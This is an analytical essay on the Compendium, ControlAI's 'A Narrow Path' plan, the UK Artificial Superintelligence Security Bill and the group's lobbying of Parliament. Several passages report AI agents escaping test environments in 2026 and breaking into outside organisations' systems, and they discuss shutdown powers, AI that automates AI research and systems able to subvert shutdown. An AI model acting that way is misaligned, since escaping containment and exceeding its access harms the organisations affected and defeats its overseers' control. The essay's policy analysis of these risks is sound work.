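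The Compendium makes that charge against much of the field, claiming that the companies in the race have co-opted many safety and governance efforts. Some of its evidence was careless. It accused Anthropic of breaking its own stated policy by releasing Claude, because the company had written that it generally does not publish work that would speed up progress in capabilities. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic explained that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and released models only when the gap between them and the public state of the art was smaller. "Publish" evidently referred to research methods. The same reader defended responsible scaling policies because companies define a threshold and its safeguards before any model gets there. A co-author of the Compendium had a good answer to this defence, in a reply to someone else. He or she asked what the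 plan is if a company's tests do detect something dangerous, and argued that nearly everything that would have to follow needs intervention on the scale of *A Narrow Path*, the policy plan that Miotti and others had published shortly before.

Leahy and colleagues' summary does not mention cognitive emulation, Conjecture's technical proposal for safer AI, although the company was still developing it. They may have left it out because they were writing for the general public. A reader would not guess that two of the summary's authors ran a company working on such a proposal. The omission also fits their argument, since no technical proposal matters if someone else builds superintelligence first.

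### The political remedy

The Compendium calls on humanity to oppose the race and build global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly". Its advice to individual readers is mostly to learn about the danger, talk about it in public and act as citizens. A commenter named Akash thought this advice, which seemed to come down to posting on Twitter and talking to friends, was too small for the emergency. He asked whether someone should really leave a good job in technical safety for that, and suggested more ambitious examples to follow. He thought the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had done more good in recent years by speaking to the public and to governments than through technical research. He could think of about ten less famous people who had moved in the same direction in the past year, a change Leahy had not yet made.

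One of the authors agreed that communication and civic action "straightforwardly don't add up" to what *A Narrow Path* requires. The author called them bottlenecks, meaning that any good plan would need them, because no government would take such measures until people everywhere knew about the danger and many were acting on it. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open whether a public that knows about the danger would demand a ban or demand that its own country win the race to superintelligence.

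A reader who was more hopeful about alignment put the same question in terms of China. People could gain time to solve alignment either by international agreement or by racing far enough ahead of everyone else. The reader thought the answer depended on whether agreement was feasible, and that the Compendium did little to settle this. The Compendium is indeed much harder on alignment research than on its own remedy. Both would need enormous effort in very little time, and both have a poor record so far, but the Compendium treats this as a reason to give up on alignment research and to join the campaign for a ban. The best defence of this position is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, whereas governments have already negotiated treaties, inspected factories and controlled exports, so a ban mostly depends on whether they want one.

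Other critics accept that the risk is real but object to putting it first. Brookings (2025) welcomed governments' turn away from existential risks at that year's Paris summit, and urged policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Yet it expected that measures to protect human safety would become necessary as AI approached human ability. Its disagreement with the Compendium is therefore mostly about timing, and the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research weakens the case for waiting. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that extreme positions about superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, weaken the governance of AI. The paper, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, says policy should concentrate on holding people accountable for AI.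 But accountability after the fact is no use if the harm is extinction, so this objection also depends on how likely one thinks the worst case is.

The commenter who had compared AI to a dump truck predicted that the Compendium would persuade nobody new. Fewer than a dozen people came to PauseAI's protests, the commenter wrote, and alignment was missing from public debate because most people didn't find it compelling, which better writing would not change. That prediction now looks wrong. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, his post set off an online panic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Lawmakers and investors began to ask about those odds too. But the alarm came from someone inside a leading company, and there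 is no sign that the Compendium, written by five of that company's critics, contributed to it.

### Corrections and the tone of the prologue

Readers on LessWrong went through the Compendium closely, and its authors accepted many of their corrections. To show how far the cost of training had fallen, the Compendium compared a bill of $43,000 in 2019 with one of $20 in 2024, a more than 2,000-fold drop. A reader noticed that the two figures were for different sizes of GPT-2, and that the large version now cost about $250, which makes the drop about 170-fold. The authors fixed this in a patch. They also had to reconsider a sentence comparing the electricity use of the largest data centres to that of 1,000 American households. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households. The figure of 1,000 is closer to the total energy used to train GPT-4, which the reader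 who raised the point put at about 1,700 households' yearly use for the chips alone, so the authors seem to have confused the power a data centre draws with the total energy used in a training run.

Some of the advice was about persuasion. One reader warned that opening with human evolution would lose about 40 per cent of Americans. Others thought the authors should not hide their real reasons, and a former creationist doubted that leaving evolution out would help, since most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is possible. Another reader wanted the authors to concede early that the idea of AI killing everyone sounds crazy. The authors answered that this kind of hedging would make them seem more uncertain and defensive than they were.

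The complaint about the prologue came from a reader who had sent a list of suggested wording changes. The prologue adapted the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing, and added, "If you do nothing, evil triumphs, and that's it." The reader thought this made AI developers sound as if they were trying to do harm, which seemed false and might make others think the authors didn't understand the situation. The reader also disliked the phrase "machines of hateful competition" and suggested "indifferent" instead. Shimi replied that the authors had deliberately made the prologue adversarial, unlike the rest of the document, and were waiting to see whether the tone really put people off.

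His answer addresses tone but not accuracy. "Hateful" contradicts the Compendium's argument that the danger comes from machines that are indifferent to people. Leahy was similarly inconsistent about the developers. On the podcast he said that few people are evil and that most bad things happen because of systems and incentives, but he also told anyone who races to AGI because others will, "You are the bad guy."

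## What ControlAI wants prohibited, from A Narrow Path to the 2026 bill

Leahy and his co-authors wanted readers of the Compendium to help stop the race to AGI, and they looked to Miotti's 2024 policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the laws that would stop it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* presents *A Narrow Path* as groundwork for the group's lobbying and says the group has since drafted bills for Britain and the United States. The British draft became the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which has the same target as *A Narrow Path* but would ban rather different things to reach it.

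### The 2024 plan

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and his co-authors, assumes that superintelligence threatens human extinction. It proposes a three-phase plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least 20 years, without any one country imposing the plan on the rest. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Phase 1, they create international institutions so that these measures survive rivalry between states and rogue developers. In Phase 2, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

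Miotti explained the figure of 20 years in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He estimated that superintelligence was three to 15 years away, and thought governments would need most of two decades to build institutions and reach agreement. Choosing a number also meant checking whether the measures, taken together, would hold for that long, whereas a vaguer aim would have allowed any measures that helped a little. The 20 years were therefore a standard for how strong the measures had to be, and Miotti did not present them as an expiry date for the prohibition. Even Phase 2 was meant to produce "transformative" AI for people to use as a tool, which he said did not mean superintelligence.

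Phase 0 would prohibit four things:

- superintelligence itself, which Miotti described on the podcast as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks;
- AI systems that improve other AI systems, because capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could check them;
- systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, because people may be unable to switch off a system that has escaped;
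- unbounded systems, meaning those whose developers can't say in advance what they will be able to do.

The rule on unbounded systems would make an aim of cognitive emulation a legal requirement. A developer could deploy a system only after making a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system will stay within stated limits. Nobody can fully do this for today's large language models. If the regulator required evidence about enough abilities, the rule could keep most general-purpose chatbots off the market and would disrupt the industry far more than a ban on superintelligence alone.

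Developers would also need a licence to train any model with more than a set amount of compute. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and be able to shut a model down, and chip makers would eventually build controls into the hardware. Regulators independent of politicians would enforce these rules and could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

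Miotti told the podcast that compute was the best available proxy for a model's ability but that law should not rest on it alone. In 2022, for example, DeepMind's Chinchilla beat its earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large, with about the same training compute. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by using more compute after a user asked a question, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover. The bans on particular abilities were meant to cover what the compute rules missed. One reader thought they would still miss too much, because regulators who watch large data centres can't easily stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

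A reader objected in more detail to the rule against AI improving AI, arguing that it addressed few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people write themselves. Another reader pointed out that developers find ChatGPT's weights by this kind of optimisation, as they do for nearly all useful AI. The definition therefore exempts ordinary software but hardly any modern AI. The rule is still narrower than it looks because it covers only the use of these systems for AI research, but that is the work the leading companies most want to automate.

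For Phase 1, *A Narrow Path* proposed a shared international research project called GUARD, which resembles the MAGIC consortium of 2023. A reader compared it to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested letting it sell shares and subscriptions to make it more acceptable to the industry. The independent regulators look harder to achieve than the project. In China, for instance, regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials want their region's companies to succeed, so other countries would have to rely more on inspections and technical checks than on a regulator's independence. A country that learned to make its own advanced chips would also have less to lose by leaving the agreement.

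### The bill's definition of superintelligence

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the group had put a full text online by May 2026. The definition in the bill that Sobel introduced in September, as Pinsent Masons quote it, differs from that text in one word, using "capability" instead of "capabilities". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), which appeared the day before the introduction, describes the same three parts: a prohibition, controls on precursors, and international negotiations. ControlAI may have altered other clauses between May and September, so the details below come from the May draft.

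ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. It counts as an artificial superintelligence system if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work.

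A court applying this definition would not have to decide what intelligence is or how a machine's compares with a person's. This is useful because ministers have treated superintelligence as disputed. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, although the government had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An MP who doubts that machines will ever think can still agree that nobody should build one able to defeat the police.

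The drawback is that the definition does not require autonomy. An amendment on emergency shutdowns that Sobel had championed earlier in the year did, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It covered AI that could "autonomously" compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Without that word, adaptive software that human hackers could use to paralyse the police might count as superintelligence, even if it acted only on their instructions. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be an entity in its own right and not a tool, as Pinsent Masons reported, but his bill's definition is wide enough to include some tools.

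### Offences and precursors

The draft makes it an offence to intentionally do things designed to develop a superintelligence or make its development easier, to recklessly disregard the risk, or to deploy or operate such a system. It would not be a defence that the person meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research. The exclusion of voluntary codes reflects ControlAI's long-standing objections to responsible scaling policies.

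Most of the draft deals with three types of precursor:

| Precursor | What it includes at the start | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips and machines designed for AI | Make designated providers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose, and make all providers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, where the system can do these things independently | Make developers take precautions against improving them, and treat deliberate improvement as helping to develop superintelligence |
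| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Prohibit it |

The Home Secretary could add to each category by regulations, but both Houses of Parliament would have to approve any that add to the lists of skills and accelerants.

The precautions for skills would include filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the listed behaviour. Developers would also have to manage abilities that aren't on the list but tend to improve those that are. Regulations on hacking might therefore end up governing how companies train models to program, because a model that gets better at finding bugs in its own code will probably get better at finding them in other people's, which is much of what hacking involves. The draft partly limits this by requiring the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. The Home Secretary would also have to publish the evidence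 that the precautions were adequate and restricted no more than necessary, and review it at least every six months.

### Three systems under the draft

A specialised model that proposes proteins for use in medicines probably counts as an AI system, but it isn't a superintelligence, because it has no way to overpower an army or a police force. It doesn't do AI research either. Its developer would have trouble only if the model could also design toxins. The skill of developing dangerous technology includes independently designing biological weapons, even if the system can't make them. If a user typed one sentence and the model returned a new toxin, a court would have to decide whether the user's part was merely "nominal" or amounted to meaningful control. Evidence that the developer had removed data on toxins from the training set would help its defence. The 2024 plan would cause the developer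 even less trouble, because the limits of a narrow system are much easier to state in advance.

The coding agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 are a harder case. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had accessed four services besides Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. The 2024 plan's ban on systems that can break out of their environment would directly cover these agents.

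They would probably not be superintelligences under the bill, because breaking into a software company is not the same as defeating the police, although a prosecutor might argue that a large group of agents able to evade investigators had circumvented the police. They would clearly have the listed skill of hacking, which the draft defines as the ability to gain unauthorised access independently. Having that skill, or running an agent that has it, would not in itself be an offence, but a developer who set out to make the next version materially better at hacking would commit one. If the improvement came only as a side effect of ordinary programming exercises, the law would presume a substantial risk, and the court would ask whether the developer had taken the prescribed precautions and acted reasonably.

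Even if no offence had been committed, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop using an agent for up to six months at a time if the agent's skills posed a material risk to national security. A separate scheme would protect developers who reported accidents, if they could show they had taken the prescribed precautions.

A future system that did AI research unaided would be the clearest case, because prosecutors would not need to prove that it was dangerous. They would mainly need to show that it had influenced the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage, and company records could provide much of the evidence. Under the draft, anyone who intentionally pursued automated AI research would face the same penalties as someone who set out to build superintelligence, even if the system was not a superintelligence.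 It could be a brilliant researcher without being able to overcome an army.

For the listed skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not repeat those words for AI research. A company could therefore have an employee approve every stage of the research without understanding any of it, and argue that the research was not autonomous. ControlAI could close this gap by using the same wording in both places.

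The Sanders and Casar bill would classify the three systems differently, because it compares what a system can do, or could easily be modified to do, with human cognitive performance. It would not cover the protein model. It would very likely cover a system that could do a human researcher's whole job, regardless of the threat that system posed to the state. It might also cover the escaped agents, since MeriTalk reports that the bill would prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

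### Who would decide, and on what evidence

In a prosecution under the British bill, a jury would decide, with help from expert witnesses, whether a system had been proved beyond reasonable doubt to be a superintelligence. No official would certify this. It would be hard to prove because nobody can safely and directly test whether a system could overpower the armed forces. Prosecutors would therefore probably rely on the precursor offences, which concern things that experts can test or that companies write down.

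Judging whether a skill has improved would still involve opinion. Under the draft, an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase, based on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Regulations could specify tests and thresholds, but the results would not be conclusive. Suppose a new model completes 46 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, up from 40 per cent for its predecessor. One expert might call this a meaningful increase and another might put it down to the choice of tasks, and a prison sentence could depend on which expert the jury believed.

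To gather evidence, inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and make a company let them test its models. They could also forbid the company to watch or record these tests, which would stop it from training the next model to pass them. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law, or was likely to, and that continuing the activity might contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension and, unlike the spring's shutdown amendment, includes no special right of appeal. Companies could presumably still ask a court to review the decision.

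The draft makes the Home Secretary the main enforcer. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), a call for legislation by a Labour supporter of a ban, had proposed the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, for that role. Under the draft, the Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority such as the institute, but would remain responsible for it. Giving the Home Secretary this responsibility fits a definition based on national security, but it also puts a politician in charge of decisions about a technical question. The 2024 plan called for regulators independent of politicians.

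Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or automating AI research, would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, and up to about £2.7 million more for every day that it continued. Courts would also have to confiscate the model's weights, code, training data and hardware, and normally destroy them.

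Individuals who were partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty of it. As a defence, they would have to show that they had not meant to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. In theory this covers junior engineers, though courts would have to consider a person's role when sentencing.

### What changed between the two texts

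The draft bill drops much of what would have burdened ordinary AI companies under the 2024 plan. It would monitor who uses compute, but it would not limit compute or require licences for training. It also has no general requirement that developers be able to say what a system will do. A British company could buy as many chips as it liked and train as large a model as it could afford, so long as it took the required precautions and avoided the listed skills and automated research. ControlAI presumably judged that MPs would find such a bill easier to support.

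The change weakens Miotti's demand in *Taking control* that companies prove a system safe before building it. The bill bans automated research without waiting for any test, and its precautions would apply during training. But for hacking, manipulation and the other skills, the bill depends largely on somebody noticing that a model has improved. If a test missed an ability, the authorities would have little reason to act. The requirement that systems be bounded would have covered that case, and the bill does not replace it.

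Sobel's bill also leaves out the scientific programme of Phase 2. In 2024, Miotti still hoped for measurements that would let developers predict an AI's abilities before building it, much as thermometers turned impressions of heat into numbers people could calculate with. This was the part of ControlAI's plan closest to Conjecture's original work. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but do nothing to find a safer way of building AI, though the omission may not reflect what ControlAI wants, since a private member's bill is a poor place to fund research.

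### Objections to the drafting

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti responded to critics' common worry that a ban would also stop useful AI. He wrote that the proposal "is not about AI in general", which he called vital for defence, science and the economy. He described superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. The draft is mostly consistent with his assurance for science and ordinary business, because translation, medical imaging and most office software don't involve the four skills.

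His answer works less well for defence and computer security. A company that trains a model to break into its customers' networks so that they can fix the weaknesses is deliberately improving a listed skill, and its good intentions are no defence. Keeping a person in charge might not help, because the test is whether the system could do the job with only nominal human involvement, however the company uses it. The prohibitions also bind the Crown, with no exemption for the armed forces or the intelligence services, so a government programme to develop AI that could design weapons by itself would come under the same clauses as a private one. ControlAI may well intend this, since a superintelligence built by the Ministry of Defence would be no safer, but defensive hacking needs either an exemption or an explicit ban.

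Some problems are drafting errors. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review the evidence, so read literally it leaves the offence without its intended penalty. The definition of autonomous research refers to itself instead of the subsection before it. Parliamentary drafters could easily correct both, and may already have done so in the version that Sobel introduced.

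The limit to British territory is more serious, because an offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in the United Kingdom. A London team that designed a model and trained it in an American data centre might therefore be liable, while a company that did everything in California would not. To address this, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections. The Home Secretary would have to report on progress every year and convene ministers from different countries at least once in each half of the year. The treaty should also let its members put pressure on countries that stay out. Within six months of the bill becoming law, the government would need plans for a superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world, and it would have to rehearse them twice a year. Sobel wants Britain to begin with its presidency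 of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

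## The campaign in the UK Parliament

Sobel already supported ControlAI when he introduced its bill. The group had spent almost two years looking for legislators like him through what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, in which staff write specific policies against superintelligence and its precursors, explain the danger directly to everyone involved in democratic decisions, and ask each person to take a public position. The plan also covers ministers, civil servants and journalists, but in Britain ControlAI's most visible work has been with MPs and peers.

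### Cold approaches and briefings

ControlAI writes to legislators, usually ones it has never dealt with, and offers to meet in person or online. At the meeting, an adviser explains why many experts think superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks the legislator to sign a short public statement. The group hopes signatories will go on to speak in debates and support amendments. ControlAI says it began this work in November 2024. The fullest account, a 2026 evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the first approaches to December 2024.

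About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff did this full time in Britain. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. When they met politicians who did not yet support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, but ControlAI had 125. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their briefing began, and they presumably account for most of the other 47 or so. More than a third of the supporters may therefore have needed little persuading.

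ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and an online tool that helps them write to politicians. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

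The evaluation's claim that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts is hard to accept literally, because six months earlier the group had finished its deepfake campaign with the public support of 64 British legislators. More than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the Commons, but peers keep their seats through an election, so ControlAI could have gone back to any peers among the 64.

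### What the supporters signed

The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which is about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs and 6 per cent of the roughly 800 peers. The other 32 sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly, where they held about 11 per cent of the 279 seats at the time. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of the 32 have probably left office. ControlAI's supporters were still giving the total as "over 125" in the autumn.

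The support is cross-party but uneven. ControlAI's published list of signatories includes 44 MPs, counting Kim Johnson, who appears twice, only once. All four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens elected in 2024 are on it, as are five of the nine Scottish National Party MPs. The list includes only three of the 121 Conservatives, one of the 72 Liberal Democrats and 25 of the 411 MPs from Labour, which has the majority needed to pass laws.

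In the statement, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, but say superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They say Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so its MPs could sign without going beyond party policy.

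The statement that ControlAI asks politicians to sign does not call for a ban, so its 125 signatures don't show how many legislators would vote for one. ControlAI asks more of constituents. On its home page, it tells the public that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent extinction and invites people to use its contact tool to demand such a law from their MPs. Starting with a modest request is a sensible way to build support, and the group doesn't hide its larger aim. The page with the statement also invites legislators to introduce its draft bill.

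In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. Two months later, ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were asking only for regulation, although ControlAI itself wanted a ban.

Some supporters have aims quite different from ControlAI's. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, as the campaign's leading voice in Parliament in July 2026. She complained that Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models. For her, success meant serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. Even Sobel, who introduced the bill,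 described the 125 supporters as backing ControlAI's call for binding regulation.

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a hereditary peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister replied that the AI Security Institute was testing models and that the government was supporting up to £15 million of research on keeping advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Ministers were answering a demand for a ban by funding alignment research, the work Conjecture had originally set out to do.

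### The "kill switch"

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed the emergency shutdown amendment, which newspapers called a "kill switch". Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help. The co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

Under the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister could order a shutdown only if three conditions held. One of the computer networks that the cyber security bill was meant to protect would have to be compromised. An AI system running in a data centre, acting by itself or under someone's direction, would have to have caused or contributed to the compromise. The compromise would also have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to infrastructure, significant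 damage to national security, or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install equipment for carrying out an order, hold regular exercises, and go through a review before reopening.

The amendment's definitions covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. They would not have covered a company's unreleased model that escaped during a test, however much damage it did. Something similar happened four months later, when OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and people who fear superintelligence worry most about this kind of accident. However, the amendment would have required ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including the development of systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

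The amendment was listed for debate in the Commons on 16 June but evidently did not become part of the bill, because supporters tried again in the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat on ControlAI's list, proposed a similar power there as a "vital safety net", TechRadar reported. The Cabinet Office rejected it, telling the BBC in comments quoted by Mondaq that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

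A British shutdown power would not reach a data centre in Texas, so the government shouldn't rely on it alone. But that is not much of a reason to go without one, since a minister may still want to stop a system in Slough that is disrupting the electricity grid. The limit on Britain's reach is a stronger objection to a British ban on superintelligence, because a system built abroad could kill people in Britain too. ControlAI evidently accepts this, since its draft bill would oblige the government to seek a treaty.

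On 19 October, ministers proposed a smaller change of their own, an amendment to help the government find out how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent similar ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. The amendment gave ministers no power to end an emergency.

### The bill, the letter and the government's answer

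By the time Sobel presented the bill, the summer's incidents had made its subject much easier to explain. Ahmed reported that OpenAI's agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realised, and that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions that seem to have started more innocently, after a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the models connected to the internet. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene in the development of superintelligence and arguing that governments had to step in whether or not such warnings were genuine.

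Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The procedure attracts attention but is a poor way to get a law passed. Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill, build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

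This letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories were backing a bill that would prohibit superintelligence. They made up about 5 per cent of the two houses. Many, including Butler and McDonnell, had signed the earlier statement, but Baroness Benjamin, a broadcaster, was not on ControlAI's list. If most of the letter's other signatories were, then well over half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were willing to go from supporting regulation to supporting a ban, which would be a success for a method that begins with a mild request.

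The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo reported that it had been considering narrower measures on national security. In July, a minister had told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, but ministers did not promise one.

The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons debates such bills from 9.30am to 2.30pm. Bills not reached by then can advance only if nobody objects, and government whips routinely object to bills that ministers oppose. Sobel's bill was so far down the list that it could have advanced that day only if nobody had objected.

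On 30 November Burnham made his fullest statement on the subject to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. He said that AI companies were getting close to systems that could improve themselves without human direction, and called this a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also had no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

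Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from criminals. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. None of the guardrails limits how capable a system may become, so a company could comply with all four and still build a superintelligence if it could show that people were able to control it.

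By the end of the year, Prime Minister Burnham accepted much of ControlAI's account of the danger and had chosen the G20 as the place to deal with it, as the letter had asked, but he still did not want a ban. He cited the government's own scientists and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with whom he had just spoken. The week before, a cyberattack had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but under his predecessor, Keir Starmer.

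### The 2026 evaluation

In the evaluation, lgonza and the co-author examined whether ControlAI had recruited legislators quickly for its size. They compared it with eight other British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, scale and political context. They took the numbers for ControlAI from its 2025 impact report, its website and its staff. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign in Parliament was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that giving it more money was probably among the best uses of funds for anyone who takes extinction risk seriously.

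Four of the comparisons are fairly close because they involve legislators signing something. The last column gives the evaluation's totals divided by the length of each campaign in months.

| Campaign | What supporters backed | Supporters | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of AI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 7.8 |
| The Big Ask | A Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
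| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |

ControlAI does well in the table, but its total of 125 includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, whom the other campaigns don't count. It recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 2.9 a month, which is the same as Zero Hour's average and less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The evaluation also gives ControlAI's share of "all parliamentarians" as 8.9 per cent, which seems to compare all 125 signatories with the membership of Westminster alone. With the devolved seats included, the share is about 7 per cent.

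The comparison is also unfair to ControlAI, whose result is impressive for three full-time advisers. The other campaigns were well known and fairly successful, and most had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Climate change and Europe were also familiar subjects, whereas few MPs had thought about superintelligence in 2024.

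lgonza and the co-author also judged how much each campaign asked of politicians, and rated ControlAI's request "high", the same as Zero Hour's. This is generous. Zero Hour's supporters had to back a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's statement repeated a manifesto promise and named no bill. "High" would be a fair rating for the September letter, which came after the evaluation.

A donor can't tell from a comparison of recruitment speeds what would have happened without ControlAI. Nobody would have signed its statement and Sobel would not have had its bill to introduce, but it is much less clear whether Parliament would have debated the subject anyway. PauseAI was also working there. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 thanked two PauseAI members for their help and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief. The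 events of the summer would have alarmed some politicians in any case.

ControlAI could have learned more about the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which legislators to approach first. Before contacting the rest, it could have compared how often each group asked questions about superintelligence or supported amendments. This comparison would still miss any influence that briefed legislators had on the others.

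The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this and invited criticism. They also let ControlAI comment on the draft before publication, so the evaluation is closer to a friendly account than to an independent audit. It praises ControlAI's efficiency on the basis of staff numbers and signatures, which don't show whether a donor's money makes a ban more likely.

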